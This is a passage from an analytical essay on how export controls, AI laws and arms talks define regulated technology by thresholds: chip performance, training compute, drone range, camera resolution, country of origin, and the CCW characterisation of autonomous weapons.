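The rule stayed on the books for another eighteen months, which confused exporters. It had moved an older licence requirement, for sales to foreign branches of Chinese companies, into a different section of the regulations, and exporters asked whether that requirement had lapsed along with the rule. BIS said in guidance that the requirement still applied, as Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June.

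In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, in exchange for 25% of the proceeds, JD Supra reported. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such licences, but they now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders or exceed half the number sold in the United States, and a US laboratory must test samples from every shipment.

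The new limits seem to have been based on existing products, since both are just above the figures for the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. BIS (2026) quoted its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", and that sales of the H200 would strengthen American industry. At the same time, the government used the same performance thresholds, which began as a proxy for military risk, to help decide which imported chips would face higher tariffs, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

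The latest revision took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the revision formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It restored the earlier list of countries for which sellers need licences and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would pass chips on. It also introduced an end-use control on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

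The 2023 thresholds still define which chips fall under 3A090. For buyers in China or Macau, separate limits of 21,000 and 6,500 determine whether officials consider a sale on its merits or presume they will refuse it.

| Nvidia chip | Made for | TPP | Density | Position under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Data centres in China | 4,992 | 6.0 | Outside until November 2023, then 3A090.a |
| H20 | Data centres in China | 2,368 | 2.9 | Outside, but the government demanded a licence in April 2025 |
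| H200 | Data centres | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a, with case-by-case review for China |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, with a licence exception for some sales |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming in China | 4,707 | 7.7 | Outside, because of the exemption for chips not meant for data centres |

### Gaming chips, hospital servers and weapons laboratories

The last row of the table depends on a note that BIS added in 2023. The note exempts from the entry any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Without it, the density threshold would have covered many ordinary graphics cards, including the RTX 4090 D. BIS said it wanted to keep the entry from covering more and more consumer chips as technology improved.

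The entry covers gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, but BIS created a licence exception for them. To use it for a sale to China, the seller had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to object. The exception did not cover sales to military users.

The performance threshold therefore includes a test of purpose. Whether a chip with a TPP of 4,700 needs a licence depends on what its maker designed it for and how the maker advertised it. The hardware doesn't stop a buyer from putting fifty gaming cards in a server room. But the 4,800 ceiling limits what a seller can gain by calling a data-centre chip a gaming chip, which makes the note harder to abuse than a test of purpose alone would be.

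Hospitals gain little from this exemption. A hospital that wants to train software on millions of X-rays needs the same data-centre chips as everybody else. A weather service buys them to run neural networks that forecast the weather from past observations. A weapons laboratory can use them to train software that recognises targets. BIS also listed combat drones, guidance for hypersonic missiles and cyber attacks among the uses that worried it. All these buyers need to multiply large tables of numbers quickly, and the chip performs the same operations on medical scans as on military images.

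TPP is a good measure of a chip's value for AI and a worse one of its value for designing warheads, although BIS gave both as reasons for the control. Traditional simulations of weather or nuclear explosions usually need 64-bit arithmetic because small errors build up over many steps. The H200 can do only about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which would give it a TPP of 2,176. A forecaster or bomb designer running such a simulation on an H200 therefore uses about a seventh of the performance that the entry counts.

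The controls also depend on the type of machine that contains the chip. One company asked BIS to exempt civilian products that contain a single controlled chip. BIS refused, because exporters could have hidden chips inside other goods. But it confirmed that the related entry for computers covers only general-purpose ones, and that a DNA sequencer does not count as a computer. A laboratory can therefore buy a sequencer without a computer licence for the chip inside, but the server that analyses the sequences has no such exemption. The same list makes an explicit exception for medicine in its entry for powerful superconducting magnets, which excludes those specially designed for MRI scanners.

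The practical burden depends mainly on where the hospital is. A German hospital can buy H200s without a US licence, but since November 2026 suppliers have generally needed one to sell them to a hospital in São Paulo, even though its doctors pose the same risk as before.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Other laws apply the same idea to the AI model itself. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that developers use to set a model's weights. For a typical language model, a common estimate is:

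training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six operations by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta published.

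An H200 performs about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second at a third of its peak speed, a realistic rate for a large training run. A developer would need roughly 115 of them running for a month to reach 10^23 operations, 11,500 to reach 10^25 and 115,000 to reach 10^26.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Consequence of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | In force |
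| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Publish safety information, with further duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Duties similar to California's | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report plans and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
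| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | At least 10^26, for models with unpublished weights | Get a licence to export the weights | Never enforced, and rescinded in November 2026 |

Article 51 of the AI Act concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that pose "systemic risk", meaning they are so capable that their failures could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The law presumes that a model is this capable if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its abilities and number of users. Llama 3.1 is above this threshold but below the American ones.

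California has no comparable procedure for individual models. Its law applies to all models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only to those, whatever they can do. Both California and the EU count the operations used to refine a model after its initial training.

The revoked American order set its threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one. The White House worried that a model trained on DNA or protein sequences might help someone design a toxin or a dangerous virus, and such models are much smaller than chatbots. A research group renting H200 chips at $3 an hour each could reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations for about $250,000.

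The threshold would have covered models that scientists use for medicine. EvolutionaryScale used about 10^24 operations to train ESM3, which generates protein sequences. Its researchers used the model to design a new fluorescent protein, of the kind biologists use to make parts of a cell glow under a microscope. A model that can propose proteins with a chosen shape can help make antibodies and might also help make a poison. The order didn't exempt medical research or forbid it, but it would have required EvolutionaryScale to send the government a report.

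### Legal triggers and outright bans

A developer that crosses any of the training thresholds, including 10^25 and 10^26 operations, may still release the model if it does the required tests and paperwork. The AI Act bans some practices outright, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, but those bans contain no compute threshold.

Export thresholds are also triggers in form, since a chip above the line needs only a licence. But when officials review applications with a presumption of denial, the licence requirement works almost like a ban. The H200, for example, was in 3A090.a both before and after 15 January 2026, and its TPP did not change, but officials changed how they treated applications to sell it in China.

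A poorly placed threshold does much less damage when it triggers further scrutiny than when it triggers a ban. If the EU's threshold covers a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money, whereas a ban on the same model might deprive a hospital of a useful tool. Officials can therefore set a trigger low and accept that it will cover some harmless models, as long as someone then looks at each case. The American biological threshold of 10^23 makes sense as a trigger of this kind, but it would have been hard to defend as the limit for a ban.

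### Whether the numbers are clear

The main argument for performance thresholds is that a company can tell in advance whether a rule applies to it. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued that training compute tends to rise with a model's abilities and risks, that developers can estimate it before training begins, and that outsiders can check it, for example from a cloud provider's records. Small companies also fall below a compute threshold, because they cannot afford large training runs. Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold used only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study, and thought it too crude to determine what safeguards a model needs.

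For chips, the claim of clarity is mostly right, but BIS had to revise its rule to make it so. The 2022 entry measured performance in trillions of operations per second without defining an operation. BIS accepted complaints that companies could calculate the figure in several ways, and it replaced the old notes with the TPP formula. One commenter warned that small companies might find the rules so complicated that they would stop legitimate sales to be safe. BIS disagreed that only a few experts could understand the rules, but it simplified the calculation.

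A factory that makes chips to another company's design may be unable to calculate a chip's TPP, because it sees the layout but may not know how fast the chip will run. Since January 2025, such a factory has had to presume that certain advanced chips are in 3A090.a and meant for data centres. It can overcome the presumption with, for example, a statement from an approved designer or evidence that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. In the second case, the number of transistors serves as a proxy for TPP, which is itself a proxy for military usefulness.

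### Ageing

A fixed performance limit covers more ordinary products as they improve. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop computer with pictures of tanks, because the machine was fast enough to exceed a US export limit for some countries. BIS has had to raise such limits repeatedly. As part of the 2023 changes, it raised the limit for ordinary computers from 29 to 70 "weighted teraflops", a measure for whole machines.

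Kaplow compared rules with standards partly by the work of drafting them, and BIS has done that work for its AI chip rules at least five times in just over four years. Drafters can schedule some changes in advance. For certain chips without fast stacked memory, for example, the transistor limit for factories rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Companies then know what to expect, but how well the schedule works depends on how accurate the drafters' forecast is.

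A fixed training threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. As computing power gets cheaper, more developers cross 10^25 operations, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. Meanwhile, better methods let other developers match an older model with far less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate has continued, a developer today would need only about a tenth as many operations to match a model that took 10^25 in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force. The Act would presume systemic risk only for the older model.

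Hooker (2024) made a broader version of this objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones, and developers can improve a model after its main training with little additional computation. She suggested thresholds that move with the distribution of recent models, combined with other measures of risk.

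Evidence from 2025 mostly supports her. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company says this took about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3. R1 solved 80% of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics competition, up from 39% for V3. A regulator who looked only at training compute would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

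Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, because the company had put more of its effort into refining a smaller model. GPT-5 was still the more capable of the two on most tests, so training compute does not always rise with capability, even among one company's models.

Models like R1 also use more computation to answer each question, which often improves the answers. No training threshold counts this computation. The EU and California could count the capacity available to run a model, but that capacity is a property of the data centre and changes from day to day. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 does use a capacity threshold, which Morrison Foerster gives as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Those chips would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, but they could immediately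 run a finished model for many users.

This evidence doesn't refute Heim and Koessler's more modest claim. A developer with 100,000 advanced chips is still more likely than one with 100 to produce a model with capabilities nobody expected, and a regulator needs some way to decide whom to question first. But the evidence weakens the case for any rule that treats models below the compute threshold as safe. The EU can address this problem by designating models below 10^25 operations, provided the Commission learns about them, whereas California's fixed definition has no such safeguard.

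### What performance leaves out

The objection that performance thresholds don't account for use is more serious for chips. One commenter told BIS that China's military systems rely mainly on older, less sophisticated chips, on which the controls would have little effect. BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons but said that the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers used to design them, need advanced chips. It also said that simply asking buyers what the chips were for would not be reliable, which is partly why it regulates performance. Chinese policy deliberately links civilian and military research, so an American exporter often cannot tell whether a sale is purely civilian.

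This is a good reason to control sales of the fastest chips to China, but it does not help much with the three systems in the earlier examples. The rescue drone might carry a small computer such as Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, which Nvidia advertises at 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is at most 2,200, and Nvidia sells it for robots and other machines, so 3A090 does not cover it. The rule would not cover the same computer on a drone carrying a grenade either. The self-driving cargo vehicle is in much the same position. The hospital's triage score is even further from any threshold, since an ordinary laptop can fit a logistic regression to thousands of patient records in a few seconds. No limit on training compute would cover it, even if it missed many heart attacks.

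## Defining by physical characteristics: drones, thermal cameras and satellites

The chip rules don't cover the small computer on the search drone, but the drone and its camera are on other export lists. Two groups of governments draw up most of the relevant entries. The United States and six other countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It now has 35 members. The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, and its 42 members include Russia and Ukraine. Neither group has a treaty or an enforcement body. Members copy the agreed lists into their own export laws, which takes time. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the EU list of November 2025 incorporated the MTCR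 list of March 2024 and the Wassenaar list of December 2024.

### How a control list describes hardware

A typical entry names a kind of object and gives measurements. The best entries measure a characteristic that weapons need and civilian products do not. For example, the European Union's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) covers satellite navigation receivers for aircraft if they still work at speeds above 600 metres per second. Airliners fly at about 250 metres per second, so the limit affects almost nobody except missile builders. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts some powerful industrial lasers if the whole machine weighs more than 1,200 kilograms, a weight that is practical in a factory but would be hard for an army to carry around.

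Many entries also contain words about purpose, and the Missile Technology Control Regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines three such phrases. A part is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other use. It is "designed or modified" for a missile if its maker gave it properties that suit one, even if it has other uses, such as a titanium-coated pump that can also move corrosive chemicals. It is "usable in" a missile if it would work there, even if nobody intended that use. An entry for pumps would therefore cover very few products with the first phrase and many with the third, which, unlike the other two, doesn't depend on the maker's purpose.

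### The missile limits

The MTCR's strictest category, Category I, includes any complete drone that can deliver at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. The founders chose these figures because a fairly crude nuclear warhead weighs about 500 kilograms, and 300 kilometres was roughly the distance at which small neighbouring states might fire one at each other. Category II includes drones that can fly 300 kilometres with any load, even a one-kilogram camera.

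The rules for measuring range matter to civilian operators. Range is the distance a drone can fly one way on full fuel, at its most efficient speed and height, with no wind. Legal limits on where it may fly and the reach of its radio link don't count. A delivery drone has to return to its base, so one that serves clinics up to 150 kilometres away has a range of at least 300 kilometres and is in Category II. Governments also have to consider whether a buyer could extend the range by replacing some of the load with fuel. A drone that carries 600 kilograms for 250 kilometres might carry 500 for 300, which would put it in Category I.

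A separate Category II entry has no minimum range or payload. It covers any drone that has a spray tank or similar device holding more than 20 litres, if the drone can navigate by itself or fly beyond its operator's direct vision. The concern is that someone could use such a drone to spread a nerve agent or a biological weapon. But the annex gives pesticides for crop dusting as an example of what such a device sprays. The only exemption is for model aircraft made for recreation or competition, so a farm drone can be on the missile list however short its range.

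The same entry affects disease control. In 2019 researchers in Zanzibar used a DJI farm drone to spray rice paddies with a liquid that stops malaria mosquitoes from developing. Its tank held 10 litres, half the limit. DJI's later Agras T40 holds 40 litres, so it covers more ground per flight but exceeds the limit. The 20-litre limit is a poor measure of danger, because a small amount of some biological agents could harm more people than a full tank of pesticide, and an attacker could use several drones.

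### Wassenaar's drones and cameras

The Wassenaar drone entry covers unarmed drones of any range that are designed to fly beyond the operator's "natural vision", which means eyesight with or without glasses. The drone must also be able to stay in the air for an hour or more, or to fly for 30 minutes to an hour and take off and stay stable in gusts of at least 46.3 kilometres an hour (25 knots). The United States used the same tests until August 2026, and BIS reprinted them in the Federal Register (2026).

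A strong breeze can reach that speed, so the gust test covers drones built for bad weather. Armies want such drones, and so do mountain rescue teams, because people tend to get lost in bad weather. A hobby drone that cannot handle such gusts is exempt if its battery lasts less than an hour. The entry has no test for artificial intelligence and applies equally to drones that a pilot steers throughout and drones that a pilot only launches.

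The camera entry depends on the detector. A modern thermal camera has a grid of elements that warm up when infrared radiation reaches them, and the number of elements determines how much detail it can show. Wassenaar members exempt common uncooled cameras that produce no more than nine images a second. The US Department of Energy lists as covered by the entry a $6,000 camera with 327,680 elements (640 by 512) that produces 30 images a second, and a security camera with 76,800 elements (320 by 240). American rules are less strict for cameras with at most 111,000 elements and 60 images a second. The security camera is within that element limit and the $6,000 camera exceeds it.

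Searchers with a smaller detector get less detail or have to fly more passes. Suppose a search drone flies at 100 metres with a lens that sees a strip of ground 73 metres wide. With 640 elements across, each covers about 11 centimetres, so a person lying on the ground spans roughly 15 elements from head to foot. With 320 elements, the same person spans about seven. To match the detail of the larger detector, the pilot has to fly at half the height, where the strip is half as wide, and make twice as many passes over the valley.

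The limit of nine images a second hinders rescuers less than the other limit. At that rate, a drone flying at 10 metres a second moves 1.1 metres between images, compared with 33 centimetres at 30 images a second. The difference matters little when the missing walker is lying still, but much more to someone tracking a car or a running soldier. Frame rate is therefore the better of the two limits, although a slow camera would make it harder for the search drone to steer itself towards a person.

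Both figures can depend on software. FLIR's E4, a cheap thermal camera, was specified to produce images of 80 by 60 pixels, but in 2013 hobbyists found that its detector had 320 by 240 elements and unlocked the full resolution by changing a settings file. A frame-rate limit set in software may be just as easy to remove, so an inspector who relies on the data sheet could class the camera wrongly.

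### Two drones, test by test

A full check requires more details about both aircraft, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the search drone can fly for 40 minutes and 25 kilometres, carries a one-kilogram packet of medicine, stays stable in gusts of 50 kilometres an hour, and has the 640 by 512 camera. The flying version of the cargo vehicle, which takes blood to a clinic, has wings. Suppose it can fly for two hours at 100 kilometres an hour, carries two kilograms, and has no thermal camera.

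| Test | Search drone | Blood delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Carries 500 kg for 300 km (MTCR) | No | No |
| Flies 300 km with any load (MTCR) | No, 25 km | No, 200 km |
| Spray tank above 20 litres (MTCR) | No tank | No tank |
| Flies beyond the operator's sight (Wassenaar) | Yes | Yes |
| Endurance (Wassenaar) | 40 minutes, so the gust test applies | Two hours, so covered |
| Stable in gusts of 46.3 km/h (Wassenaar) | Yes, so covered | Irrelevant |
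| Thermal camera above nine images a second (Wassenaar) | Yes, so the camera is covered too | No camera |
| US export licence since August 2026 | Probably needed for nearly every country | Needed for only a few countries |

The Wassenaar tests, which the EU still uses, cover both drones. The makers could avoid this by making the drones worse. For example, neither the search drone nor its camera would be covered if the drone became unstable in gusts above 45 kilometres an hour and the camera took only nine images a second. If the blood service wanted to reach a clinic 160 kilometres away, its drone would need a range of 320 kilometres for the round trip. That would put it on the missile list, even though it would still carry two kilograms of blood.

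Only the camera test concerns what makes the search drone resemble a weapon. A camera drone with no release mechanism or recognition software would get the same result in every row.

### What it means to be on a list

As with chips, exporters of listed items usually need a licence, and governments grant most applications. The rules come closest to a ban in MTCR Category I. Members should have "a strong presumption to deny" those sales whatever their purpose, and allow them only on rare occasions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The guidelines forbid exports of factories for Category I systems outright. Members have much more freedom with Category II, which includes the farm drone and the long-range blood drone.

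Preparing a licence application and waiting for approval takes weeks, which is too long for a rescue team that wants to fly to an earthquake tomorrow. Governments can reduce this burden without changing the control list. In January 2026 BIS let American companies send long-range cargo drones and crop-spraying drones to a group of close partners without an individual licence, provided they notified the government and kept records. Drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres did not qualify. BIS expected the changes to reduce licence applications by only about 30 a year, but that figure does not include foreign customers who had bought Chinese drones to avoid the paperwork.

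### The United States changes its lines

BIS went further in August, dropping the gust test and raising the endurance threshold to three hours. For drones below that threshold, it kept only controls against terrorism and military use. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the gust test had covered many widely available commercial drones. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026), BIS had concluded that many of its old limits no longer marked a meaningful difference for national security.

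The blood drone gains most. Wilson Sonsini explains that drones that fly for under three hours now need no licence for most customers outside Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and the sanctioned parts of Ukraine. Sellers must check buyers in China and five other countries for military use or connections. But the new entry has no minimum endurance, so makers of short-flight drones that were previously outside it now have to make these checks too.

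The search drone gains much less, because BIS kept the stricter controls on drones of any endurance that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* quotes the reason: adversaries could buy cheap drones with "high-performance, easily-removable payloads" and take the payloads off. The reasoning is sound, since anyone who buys a drone with a removable camera also gets the camera. Sellers of such drones need a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. As a result, the search drone is now harder to export than the blood-delivery drone, which flies eight times as far and would make a better long-range weapon.

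The American changes to the missile limits were more controversial. From 2017 the United States proposed that MTCR members treat some slower drones more leniently. The regime, which needs every member's agreement, did not adopt the proposals. In July 2020 the Trump administration acted alone and announced that it would treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not exceed 800 kilometres an hour. The Reaper, an American military drone that flies at up to about 480 kilometres an hour, is well below that limit, while a Tomahawk cruise missile, at about 880, is above it. The Biden administration kept the policy.

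In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews fighter jet exports. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. An American official told Reuters that the aim was to avoid leaving the market to Turkey and China.

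The thresholds of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres stayed in the annex throughout. The government changed only how it handles applications, as it did with the H200 chip in January 2026.

The missile limits have long treated drones more strictly than fighter jets. An F-16 can carry several tonnes for more than 300 kilometres, but the MTCR doesn't cover aircraft with a pilot on board. Supporters of the change can fairly ask why a slower aircraft with a smaller load should face a presumption of refusal because its pilot sits on the ground. One answer is that training fighter pilots takes years, and drones reduce that obstacle. Some experts have also warned for decades that a hostile government could convert large drones into cruise missiles, although RAND, an American research institute, played down this risk in 2014 and 2018.

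Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, raised a different objection in 2018, that relaxing the rule for drones could help to legitimise relaxing it later for conventionally armed missiles. His objection is the stronger one because it would apply even if every Reaper went to a responsible buyer. A voluntary regime depends on members interpreting its numerical limits the same way, and other exporters can now set their own speed limits.

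The Wassenaar Arrangement also needs consensus, and Russia is a member, but its lists still change. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated the entries for imaging sensors and cameras and removed underwater vision and lighting systems they no longer considered militarily significant.

### China's parts list and military-use ban

China belongs to neither group, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the MTCR's guidelines. For small drones, China matters more than any member because DJI, based in Shenzhen, makes most of the world's supply. Soldiers on both sides of the war in Ukraine used DJI's camera drones to find targets and drop grenades.

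In July 2023 the Chinese government announced two sets of rules, which took effect that September. One required export licences for certain drone parts, including engines, infrared cameras, lasers, radios and anti-drone equipment. The other, a temporary control lasting up to two years, required licences for complete civilian drones above a set weight if they could fly beyond the operator's sight for at least 30 minutes and had a listed feature, such as a sensitive thermal camera or a device for dropping loads.

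Of all the physical tests in these lists, the one for a dropping device comes closest to the dangerous act. Such devices turned camera drones into bombers in Ukraine, yet neither Wassenaar nor the MTCR tests for them, except for sprayers. The test also covers search drones, because rescue teams need the same device to drop medicine.

The government dropped the temporary control a year later, from September 2024, and adjusted the parts list, adding certain infrared cameras, target-marking lasers and precise motion sensors. It also banned exports of any unlisted civilian drone if the exporter knows or should know that the buyer will use it for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Under the parts list, which sets physical limits, a Chinese company can sell a search drone to a foreign fire brigade without a licence if its parts are below those limits, but the ban, which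 depends on end use, prevents it from selling the same drone to an army.

This division is sensible in principle, because complete consumer drones have too many harmless buyers to require a licence for each sale, while a factory that orders 10,000 thermal cameras is worth questioning. But it relies on sellers to notice military buyers. Drones and parts kept reaching both armies in Ukraine, often through traders in other countries. The parts controls also slowed deliveries to civilian drone makers, who buy the same motors and cameras as military drone makers.

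### Drones sorted by country of origin

The United States also restricts drones by where they are made. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of equipment that threatens national security. Because drones contain radios, they need FCC approval to be sold in the country, and new foreign models can no longer get it. The government's concerns included foreign surveillance, remote interference and dependence on Chinese suppliers.

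The rule excluded foreign drones regardless of their weight, range, camera or use, so if a Chinese drone and an American one had identical specifications, only the Chinese one would be excluded. It applied equally to drones from France or Switzerland, although Congress had been concerned mainly with the Chinese companies DJI and Autel.

It has several exemptions. Shops may still sell models that the FCC had already approved, and owners may still fly them. In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones on the Defense Department's list of approved models and drones that meet the American content standard for government purchases, both until the start of 2027. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security can also clear particular products.

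The evidence from emergency services comes mostly from earlier restrictions of the same type, and it is partly anecdotal. In January 2020 the Interior Department, which fights wildfires on federal land, grounded its fleet of about 800 drones, except for emergencies, because of concerns about Chinese parts. The *Financial Times* reported on an internal memo that criticised the department's refusal to buy 17 drone systems for lighting controlled fires, which burn off dry vegetation before a wildfire reaches it. According to the memo, crews now had to light these fires from crewed aircraft, which put them at more risk.

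Florida stopped its public agencies from using Chinese drones in 2023. An Orlando police sergeant told state senators that the force's approved replacements had failed five times in 18 months, while its Chinese drones had not failed in five years. The state offered $25 million to help agencies buy new ones. One force's experience is weak evidence about American drones in general, and makers have improved their products since then. But a high replacement cost is plausible because, by a widely quoted count, more than 80% of the roughly 1,800 state and local police and emergency agencies that fly drones have DJI models.

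The federal rule is less strict than Florida's because fire brigades can keep the drones they own. But when a drone crashes or its batteries wear out, they won't be able to buy the same model if it is no longer on sale. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) reports that since 3 September 2026 imported drones with thermal imagers have faced a 100% tariff, compared with 25% for other drones weighing up to 25 kilograms at take-off. The rate is at most 15% for some imports from Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The thermal camera, which firefighters use to see through smoke, therefore puts a search drone in the import class with the highest tariff and the export class with stricter controls.

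A drone's country of origin is a reasonable proxy for some of the harms that concern the government. A company subject to Chinese law could receive orders from Beijing, and no measurement of the drone would reveal this. But the harm also depends on what the drone films. Footage of a flooded village is much less useful to a foreign intelligence service than footage of a naval base, and the FCC's rule makes no distinction between them.

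### Commercial satellites, 1999 to 2014

Researchers and governments have studied the US listing of commercial satellites as munitions more closely than any other broad technology listing. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Loral, crashed seconds after launch. Loral's engineers helped review the accident, and members of Congress feared that their advice would help China build better missiles. Congress responded with a law that moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's dual-use list to the US Munitions List, which the State Department runs for weapons, effective 15 March 1999.

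The new listing covered satellites as a class, so a television satellite and its specially made parts fell under the same rules as a satellite that guided bombs. Even allies needed licences, often just to discuss a design. Mike Gold, a lawyer for the space company Bigelow Aerospace, used to illustrate the result with an aluminium stand that held one of the company's spacecraft upright before a launch in Russia. The stand looked like a coffee table, and the company had to pay for guards to watch it.

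American companies lost much of their market share over the same period. The Aerospace Industries Association, the industry's lobby group, put the American share of world satellite exports at 73% in 1995 and 25% in 2005. Ryan Zelnio estimated in *The Space Review* in 2006 that American firms had won an average of 83% of the commercial satellite market before the listing and about 50% after it. The two estimates measure different things, and the first starts four years before the listing, so it includes any decline that had already begun.

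The main evidence that the listing caused the decline is how customers behaved. European manufacturers saw an opportunity, and the French-Italian company that is now Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites with no parts on the American munitions list. Chinese rockets launched several of these satellites. Foreign buyers had a reason to skip American bids they might once have considered, because a licence could arrive late or with conditions.

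Other things changed at the same time. European manufacturers merged into larger companies with government support, the euro was weak for several years after 1999, and the collapse of the telecoms boom cut orders for all manufacturers. Boeing, one of the largest American manufacturers, had faults in the solar panels of a new satellite model. Operators worldwide order only about 20 large communications satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts can move a country's share by 10 or 20 percentage points.

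A 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force gives a more direct estimate. American space companies attributed about $588 million a year in lost foreign sales to export controls between 2003 and 2006, and spent another $49 million a year on compliance. The reported lost sales were about 6% of world revenue from satellite manufacturing, which was then around $10 billion a year. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than the fall in market share. However, the companies could report only the sales they knew they had lost, which left out buyers who never asked for an American bid. The listing probably caused a substantial part of the decline, but the available figures don't show how much. Small suppliers had the highest compliance costs in proportion to their foreign sales.

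In 2012 the Defense and State Departments advised Congress that most communications satellites could return to the dual-use list without harming national security. In January 2013 Congress gave the president the power to return them, and most commercial satellites moved back on 10 November 2014. Exports to China remained forbidden.

The government replaced the broad category with physical limits like those for drones and cameras. A satellite that photographs the Earth, for instance, stayed on the munitions list if its telescope had an opening wider than 35 centimetres. Companies soon pointed out that telescopes on ordinary commercial imaging satellites were starting to exceed this limit, and in January 2017 the government raised it to 50 centimetres.

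## Defining by capability: the UN talks on autonomous weapons

None of the measurements on these control lists shows whether a drone picks its own targets, so the states discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW have tried to define these weapons by what they can do.

The talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus, so any member of the convention can block a text. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, when its task was to write "a set of elements" for a possible agreement. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report containing these elements, and paragraph 25 sets out which weapons the elements cover. The members call the paragraph a characterisation, not a definition, because they expect to revise it.

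### What makes a weapon autonomous under paragraph 25

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari examines the main sentence of the characterization. It covers one or more weapons combined with technological components, all "operating together", if the combination is "capable of" three tasks: identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it. The combination must be able to do this both "in a way that results in loss of life" and with no human operator stepping in.

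The system therefore has to include at least one weapon. The convention does not define "weapon", but a packet of medicine is plainly not one. The other components, such as cameras, software and radio links, may be in the same machine or spread across several. Russia, Brazil and Pakistan insisted on covering systems whose parts are in different places. Otherwise an army could avoid the rule by putting the camera on one drone and the explosive on another.

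Identifying means recognising what an object is, selecting means choosing it for attack, and engaging means attacking it. A system must be able to do all three to meet the definition. A radar that finds and ranks enemy aircraft but needs an officer to fire the missile does not meet it. Norway, which wanted a broad text, called it a big concession to accept identification as a further requirement, since earlier wording had made it an alternative.

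The system must also be able to kill, though it need not kill anyone in a particular attack, and it must be able to work without an operator. A soldier who watches the screen, ready to call off an attack, does not take the system outside paragraph 25, because the system could still do everything if the soldier did nothing.

Three subparagraphs adjust this main sentence:

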